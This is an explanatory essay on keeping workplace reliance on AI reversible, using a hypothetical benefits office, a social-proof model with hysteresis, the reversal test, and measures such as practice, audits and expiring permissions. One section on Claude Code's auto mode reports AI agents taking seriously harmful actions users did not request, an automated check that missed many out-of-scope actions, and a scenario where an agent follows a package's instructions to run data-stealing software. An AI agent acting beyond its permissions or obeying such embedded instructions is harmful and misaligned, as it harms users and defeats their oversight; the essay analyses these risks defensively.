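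The customers may have adapted to their supply in sensible ways, for example by buying candles or a freezer. But people can also become attached to what they have without adapting to it. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, students received either a mug or a bar of chocolate for filling in a questionnaire and could then swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had been given a few minutes earlier.

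A refusal to go back is therefore weak evidence that the present arrangement is better. A refusal to start using AI is also weak evidence that working without it is better, so this argument doesn't favour critics of AI over its users.

### How colleagues make unchecked use normal

People also take their expectations from one another. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who, for each of a series of tasks, work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. Their choice depends on their own ability, the effort involved and how good they think the AI is. They learn how good an answer was only if they verify it, while accepting it unchecked leaves them with a vaguer and more favorable impression.

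Letting these people learn from one another's experience made their levels of trust more alike, but usually didn't make them rely on AI more overall. It did when Biswas made unchecked use more attractive to people who saw their colleagues doing it, an effect known as social proof. With poor AI and hard tasks, people verified 29 per cent of tasks without social proof and 0.2 per cent when it was strongest.

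A simplified version of the model shows how such a change might become hard to reverse. It has only two options, accepting unchecked and being careful. If *u* is the share of people who accept unchecked, the population settles where:

*u* = σ(θ(*su* − *c*))

*c* is the advantage of being careful when nobody else's behaviour matters, and *s* is the strength of social proof, so *su* is the pull of colleagues who accept without checking. θ measures how strongly people respond to a difference between the two options. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a share between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 1/2.

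When θ = 10, *s* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.30, the population can stay at either of two levels. If 7 per cent of people accept AI output unchecked, the expression in brackets is 10 × (0.6 × 0.07 − 0.30) = −2.58, and σ(−2.58) is 0.07, so the population stays at 7 per cent. At 93 per cent, the expression is +2.58, and the population stays at 93 per cent. A population at exactly 50 per cent would also stay there, but the slightest disturbance would move it towards 7 or 93 per cent.

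Two stable states can exist only if θ*s* is greater than 4 (here it is 6) and the advantage of being careful is within a certain range, about 0.26 to 0.34 for these numbers. The table shows what happens if that advantage falls slowly from 0.40 to 0.25 and then rises again. The left-hand results run down the table, and the right-hand results run back up.

| Advantage of being careful (*c*) | Accept unchecked, while *c* is falling | Accept unchecked, while *c* is rising again |
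|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.35 | 4% | 4% |
| 0.34 | 4% | 82% |
| **0.30** | **7%** | **93%** |
| 0.26 | 18% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 96% | 96% |

Suppose the advantage of being careful at the benefits office is 0.30, and 7 per cent of staff accept drafts unchecked. A software update makes claimants' files slow to open, the advantage drops to 0.25, and nearly everyone stops checking. When the supplier fixes the update, the advantage returns to 0.30, but the staff don't go back to checking, because each of them now works among people who don't. This effect is called hysteresis, and to overcome it the office would have to raise the advantage above 0.34.

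However, the full simulation didn't behave like this. Biswas ran it from both low-trust and high-trust starts and got the same result at every strength of social proof, even with θ raised to 30. People checked gradually less as social proof grew stronger. There was no sudden jump because the simulated people differed from one another, chance played a part, and the advantage of being careful kept changing as they learned.

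So the equation shows how unchecked use could become hard to reverse, but not that this actually happens. In further runs of the full simulation, making verification very visible to colleagues led everybody to verify. Making verification easier raised the share of verified tasks only from 4 to 12 per cent.

Lambiotte did find hysteresis in simulations of individual people, but those people differed only in skill. The model leaves out the kind of variety that smoothed the change in Biswas's full simulation. Real caseworkers vary widely, so it would be worth testing whether the trap in Lambiotte's model persists when the simulated people vary widely too.

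### When nobody thinks of going back

A recruit who never saw how the benefits office used to work may not object to deciding claims from the file, because it hasn't occurred to her that there is another way to decide them.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt examined a stronger version of this in "Rationality and the Unthinkable", from his 1988 collection *The Importance of What We Care About*, where people cannot bring themselves to take an action even when they have the opportunity and some reason to. Zimmerman (1995), in *Responsibility Regarding the Unthinkable*, explains that someone who finds an action unthinkable can still imagine it but can't treat it as a serious option. His example is Connie, who sees a bleeding child calling for help in the street while other people walk by. She can picture herself doing the same, but for her it is out of the question.

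Frankfurt did not regard this as a defect. Connie's inability comes from her compassion, and she is glad of it. Zimmerman contrasts her with an agoraphobe who can't leave his house and wishes he could. Unlike him, Connie identifies with what stops her.

At the start, a caseworker at the benefits office might have found it unthinkable to refuse a family's rent money when nobody had read their file. Five years later she may do it several times a day. People who worry about drift should fear this kind of change most, because she has lost a limit she once identified with.

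The manager doesn't consider deciding claims by hand, but the thought doesn't horrify her, so Frankfurt's account of aversion explains little about her case. The practical effect is similar, though, because in both cases no one works out what the alternative would require.

Asking her what she would do if the supplier doubled its price can show whether she has considered going back. If she says that working by hand would take 14 more caseworkers, she has considered it and rejected it. If she names only rival suppliers, she may not have thought about it. By this standard, the developers in the METR trial were unwilling to go back but still able to consider it. One developer from the earlier trial wrote, "I'm torn", explaining that they wanted to help with the research but really liked using AI.

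People can also start considering an option again. Zimmerman points out that Connie can't seriously consider ignoring the child now, but could harden herself so that she could consider it later. A manager has an easier task, because she only needs to estimate what the alternative would cost or try it for a week.

### Whether it matters

None of this shows that being unable to go back is bad. People are much better off with writing and anaesthesia, even though they can no longer go back to doing without them. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of a king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. He was probably right that they would train their memories less, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get that training back. Before anaesthesia, surgeons prized speed because their patients were awake. Few surgeons today would know how to work like that, many modern operations would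 be impossible without anaesthesia, and no decent hospital would consider going back.

Zimmerman distinguishes what a person finds unthinkable from what it is appropriate to find unthinkable. It is appropriate for a surgeon to rule out operating on a conscious child when anaesthetic is available, but not for an office to rule out deciding claims by hand during a long outage, while families wait for rent money.

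The reversal test can help people judge whether they are defending an arrangement only because they are used to it. Bostrom and Ord devised it for debates about improving human intelligence, but it works for anything that can go up or down. Someone who thinks that raising a quantity would make things worse must also say whether lowering it would make things better. If they say that both changes would be bad, they need to explain why the present level is the best one. Most levels aren't the best, so without an explanation there is reason to suspect a bias towards the status quo.

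In month 36 the unchecked acceptance rate is 56 per cent. A manager who refuses to go back to 40 should say whether she would like the rate to rise to 72. If so, she should have evidence that the drafts are good enough. If not, she must explain how the office reached the right rate without ever choosing one. A critic who opposes a rise to 72 should likewise say whether he would lower the rate to 40. If he would, he isn't just defending the current rate, but he still has to show that 40 is better.

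Bostrom and Ord accept two good answers to the test. One is that the burden of changing can justify leaving things alone, as with the United States keeping its old units of measurement although the metric system is better. The other is that a change may carry too much risk. For the benefits office, the burden is modest. Going from 56 to 40 per cent means 160 more checks a month, and at 15 minutes each that is 40 hours, or two hours per caseworker. Even a heavy burden would show only that the office should stay where it is, not that the drift there was good.

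A second version, the double reversal test, takes such costs into account. Suppose the supplier adds a one-click approval button that would push the rate from 56 to 72 per cent. The manager introduces a rule requiring more checks, which keeps it at 56. A year later the supplier removes the button, and with the rule still in force the rate starts to fall towards 40. If she would not repeal the rule to bring the rate back up to 56, she apparently thinks that 40 is better than 56 even after allowing for the extra work, and she had a good reason to introduce the rule before the button appeared.

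Bostrom and Ord note that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie somewhere within a wide range. The test is therefore less useful for deciding whether an office should give up AI altogether than for deciding whether it should do somewhat more checking. Even when the test reveals a bias, it may not show which level is right.

Harmless dependence can be told from the harmful kind partly by asking what would happen if the thing people depend on got worse. When an anaesthetic fails, people who can respond usually notice quickly, whereas the office's bad drafts can go unnoticed for years. It also matters whether the people who benefit are the ones harmed by failures. The surgeon's patient benefits from the anaesthetic, but in the office the staff save time and the claimants suffer the errors, so the staff's contentment is weak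 evidence that claimants are well served.

Control over the tool also matters. A supplier can withdraw its software or double the price, which nobody can do with writing, and it can charge more when its customers are less able to leave. Competition limits this danger. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of different chatbots valued them, which may mean that ordinary users could switch without losing much. They would then depend on chatbots in general rather than on one company. An office that has built its payment system around one supplier's software is more exposed to price rises or withdrawal.

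The most important difference is whether people still need the skill they are losing. Once patients were unconscious, surgeons no longer had to be so fast, and losing that speed didn't make them any worse at noticing a bad anaesthetic. Caseworkers still need to know how to decide a claim, because they use that knowledge to check whether a draft is right. If they lose that skill, they also can't tell whether they can do without it.

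## Ways to keep reliance reversible

It is usually easier to keep a skill than to rebuild it, so the benefits office should maintain its ability to work without AI before anyone wants to return to doing so. The manager can choose from several measures, but all of them take staff time and any of them can become a formality.

### Practice without the AI

Aviation regulators have dealt with reliance on automation for decades. In a 2013 safety notice, "Manual Flight Operations", the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported an increase in errors when pilots flew by hand. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually when their workload was low, and to include manual flying in training. US rules also require pilots who carry passengers to have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days.

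An airline can easily ignore encouragement to fly by hand, and in 2016 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA could not say how often airline pilots did so. The landing rule is easier to enforce, but it mostly gives pilots practice in handling the aircraft, which was not the main weakness of the pilots in Casner's simulator study.

Caseworkers should therefore practise working out from the file alone what a claimant is owed and which documents are missing, as the software now does for them. In the withdrawal test, a caseworker decided 30 claims a month by hand, compared with 50 using the drafts. In a 150-hour month, that is five hours a claim instead of three. If all 20 caseworkers decided two claims a month by hand, the office would spend an extra 80 hours a month, a little under 3 per cent of its working time.

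Two a month is a guess, since nobody has measured how fast this skill fades. But over a quarter, the practice produces 120 unaided decisions, enough to estimate accuracy to within about 7 percentage points. If accuracy falls, the office can schedule more practice. If the practice fails, it will most likely be because a supervisor cancels it in a busy month and, since most months are busy, keeps cancelling it.

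### Deciding before seeing the draft

A caseworker can also record her own decision before the software shows her the draft. Researchers use this order to measure reliance, as in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), but an office can use it in its daily work.

In "To Trust or to Think", a randomised experiment published in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's advice. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an office that adopts one should expect complaints.

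Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. If the AI's drafts are much better than the caseworkers' own decisions, deciding first on every claim could leave claimants worse off.

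The office could therefore use this method only for the practice claims and possible refusals. The caseworker can also compare her decision with the draft when she sees it afterwards. The method has stopped working when people type "approve" just to make the draft appear.

### Making checks cheaper and more visible

People check more when checking is easy. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the AI's answer easier than solving the maze alone. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate.

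An explanation that only sounds convincing can lead people to accept a wrong answer. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

For the benefits office, a useful interface would link each figure in a draft to the payslip or letter it came from. If that cut the cost of a check from $10 to about $3.30, then at a 5 per cent error rate the office would, under the stakes rule, check any claim where an error would do more than $67 of harm, instead of $200. The software could also give a separate assessment for each type of evidence. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), some people judging used-car prices saw one AI assessment based on the photographs, another based on the listed details, and an overall one. A draft could similarly show when the payslips and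 the claimant's form support different decisions.

Links lead only to documents the software used, so they won't help a caseworker notice one that is missing. She may also start to assume that a draft is right because it has links.

In Biswas's simulation, letting colleagues see who checks the AI's work helped more than making checks easier. The same might be true in a real office, but a public count of checks would probably lead some people to open files without reading them.

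### Hints instead of answers

New recruits have yet to learn the job, so the office could set the software to give them hints. The best randomised evidence comes from a school. For a 2025 paper, "Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning", Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without it. Students with a tutoring version, which gave hints that teachers had helped to design, did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

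The hints therefore largely prevented the harm but didn't improve exam results, and teachers had to spend time preparing them. This evidence is stronger than the comparison between hints and answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because people in that experiment chose for themselves how to use the chatbot.

In the office, a hint might be the name of the rule that applies to a claim, or a question about whether the file covers all of the claimant's income. Giving only hints fails as soon as a recruit can get the full answer from a colleague's screen or a chatbot on her phone.

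### Random audits

An audit of accepted drafts shows whether the office has a reason to return to its earlier practice. Expecting an audit may also change how people work. Benjamin Olken's "Monitoring Corruption" (2007) reports a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4 to 100 per cent reduced unexplained spending by eight percentage points. Olken was studying theft, and a tired caseworker may respond less to the prospect of an audit than someone padding an invoice.

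Suppose a reviewer checks 60 drafts a month, chosen at random from those that staff accepted unchecked. At 15 minutes each, this takes 15 hours a month. Of the 180 drafts she checks in a quarter, she should find three or four with errors if the error rate is 2 per cent, and about nine if it is 5 per cent. If she raises an alarm whenever she finds eight or more, she would raise a false one in about 3 per cent of quarters when the rate is still 2 per cent. She would catch a rise to 5 per cent in the first quarter about two times in three, so even a decent audit can take six months to detect a decline.

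An audit becomes a formality when the reviewer starts agreeing with every draft she reads. The office can test for this by adding a few drafts with known errors to each month's sample and counting how many of those errors she catches.

### Permissions that run out

Most permissions last until somebody withdraws them, so nobody has to look at them again. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. That share was growing by roughly a percentage point a week, and many of the rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

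Permission to skip checks can be set to expire, so that checks resume by default. The manager could let staff accept simple renewals unchecked for six months, after which the software would require checks again unless she extended the permission using new audit results. OpenAI applies a similar idea to single tasks in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Before booking a business trip to London, for example, ChatGPT should propose firm limits, such as a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*.

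Expiry dates can force lawmakers to make a real decision, but often they don't. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act an end date, then made 14 of them permanent at the first renewal. But one of the other two lapsed briefly in 2015, and Congress restored it in a law that ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

The office should use only a few of these permissions. If thirty come up for renewal every month, the manager will renew them all without reading them.

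### People and records

When ransomware hit the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019, staff went back to pen and paper and ran some production lines by hand. In some plants, retired workers returned to help. The company could do this because people who remembered the old methods were still alive and willing to help, which is not something a company can count on.

The benefits office can work out how many people it needs. Its 20 caseworkers can decide 600 claims a month by hand, which would leave 400 waiting after a month-long outage. With nine more trained people, it could decide 870. The remaining 130 would take under three months to clear at 50 extra claims a month, which meets the manager's standard. The nine could be former caseworkers who now work elsewhere in the agency. Giving each of them a day's practice every quarter would take 36 working days a year.

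They would also need up-to-date written guidance, access to files without the drafting software, and a way to enter a decision in the payment system by hand. Keeping a training course may matter just as much, because faster relearning made it easier to go back in Lambiotte's simulations. Reserve lists and manuals go out of date unnoticed because nobody uses them until something breaks.

### The dispute over approving every step

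Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that asking a person to approve each of an AI system's actions leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic has replaced many of Claude Code's approval prompts with an automated check, which blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user.

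Anthropic's strongest evidence is the experiment in which testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The company also says that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes but only 3 per cent of individual requests for permission. People may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own settings and may have used them for different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

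Critics mostly accept that the prompts don't work. Willison (2026) is one of them, but he wants more independent confirmation that the automated check resists attackers. He imagines an agent following a software package's instructions to download a helper program before running some tests. The program then steals the user's data. He doubts any version of the check could stop this, and would rather run agents where they can't reach anything harmful.

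BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a test in which an earlier version of the check failed to block 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Anthropic's figure of 89 per cent blocked comes from a later version and a different set of commands, so the two results are compatible. They show how much the catch rate can depend on which actions a tester tries.

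Hightower (2026) points out that if a company's written policy says a developer approves each action, that policy became false when the supplier changed the default, unless someone had already locked in the old setting. The company could lose a safeguard without anyone there deciding to give it up.

Anthropic is probably right that approving every step protects people very little. But an automated check gives users no practice at reviewing, and when it hands control back after repeated blocks, they may have reviewed nothing for weeks. Limiting what the agent can reach protects people even when nobody is paying attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The benefits office should likewise have staff read fewer files properly instead of clicking "approve" on every draft.

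### What developers say they owe users

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training, says Claude should not encourage people to rely on it more than is good for them. Reliance is fine if it is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". For example, a user who asks for a working program may not want to learn how to write one, but relying on Claude may not be fine if they have said they want to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about them having other sources of support.

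This is a sensible standard, but drift can weaken it. A caseworker who has come to find files tedious may sincerely endorse never opening one, so it would be better to ask what she would have endorsed before she started using the drafts. Her endorsement also doesn't settle whether the arrangement is fair to claimants.

OpenAI made human agency one of five core values in its October 2026 Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may help a user reconsider an angry email, but should leave the decision to them.

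If a user has told ChatGPT to stop them ordering sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate cake, ChatGPT should check once and then order it if they confirm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. Anyone who asks a chatbot for hints only has the same problem, since they can cancel the rule in their next message. An employer has more control, because OpenAI lets an application's developer set limits that its users must work within. The benefits office could have its supplier lock the hints-only setting for recruits.

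Both companies admit their models don't always behave as these documents describe, and both have a commercial reason to want more use. Anthropic writes in the constitution that Claude is central to its commercial success, and it promotes the automated check partly because users can leave its models working for hours. Customers may want that, but a supplier that charges by use earns less when a customer practises without the product, so the office shouldn't rely on its supplier to suggest a practice schedule.

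OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance, which examine how an assistant responds to people who may be too attached to it. The company reported that an update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. However, OpenAI set the standard and reported the result itself, and the work concerned people in distress, who are in a different position from a caseworker who fears she can no longer decide a claim. The manager could send the office's assistant a dozen messages expressing that fear and see whether it suggests practice or merely offers reassurance.

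### A plan for the benefits office

The plan below uses the review band of 35 to 45 per cent. An office already at 56 per cent starts above the band, so someone senior must either bring the rate down or record the evidence for leaving it there.

| Part | What the office does | Sign that it has become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Logs each month the share of drafts accepted without opening the file | Files stay open for only a few seconds |
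| Fixed baseline | Keeps the original 20 per cent on every chart, with the date and source of any later baseline | The chart starts this year |
| Review band | Holds a review when the three-month average passes 35 per cent; returns to 35 unless audits support a higher rate; requires a senior decision before 45 | Every review raises the limit |
| Audit rate | Checks 60 randomly chosen unchecked drafts a month, plus a few with planted errors | The reviewer misses the planted errors |
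| Practice schedule | Has each caseworker decide two claims a month before seeing the draft; runs an unannounced one-day drill each year | Practice decisions always match the drafts, or busy teams skip them |
| Expiring permissions | Ends each permission to skip checks after six months unless new audit results support it | Nobody has ever refused a renewal |
| Reserve | Keeps nine trained people on call, and tests the guidance and manual entry during the drill | The list includes people who have left |
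| Named person | Gives one person, whose targets don't depend on speed, the power to restore checks | They can't name anything their reports have changed |

The audits and practice claims would take about 95 hours a month, roughly 3 per cent of the office's working time. If the manager can't get that much time, she should keep the audits and the fixed baseline and reduce the practice to one claim a month. Without the audits, she would have no good way to know whether the office needed to go back.
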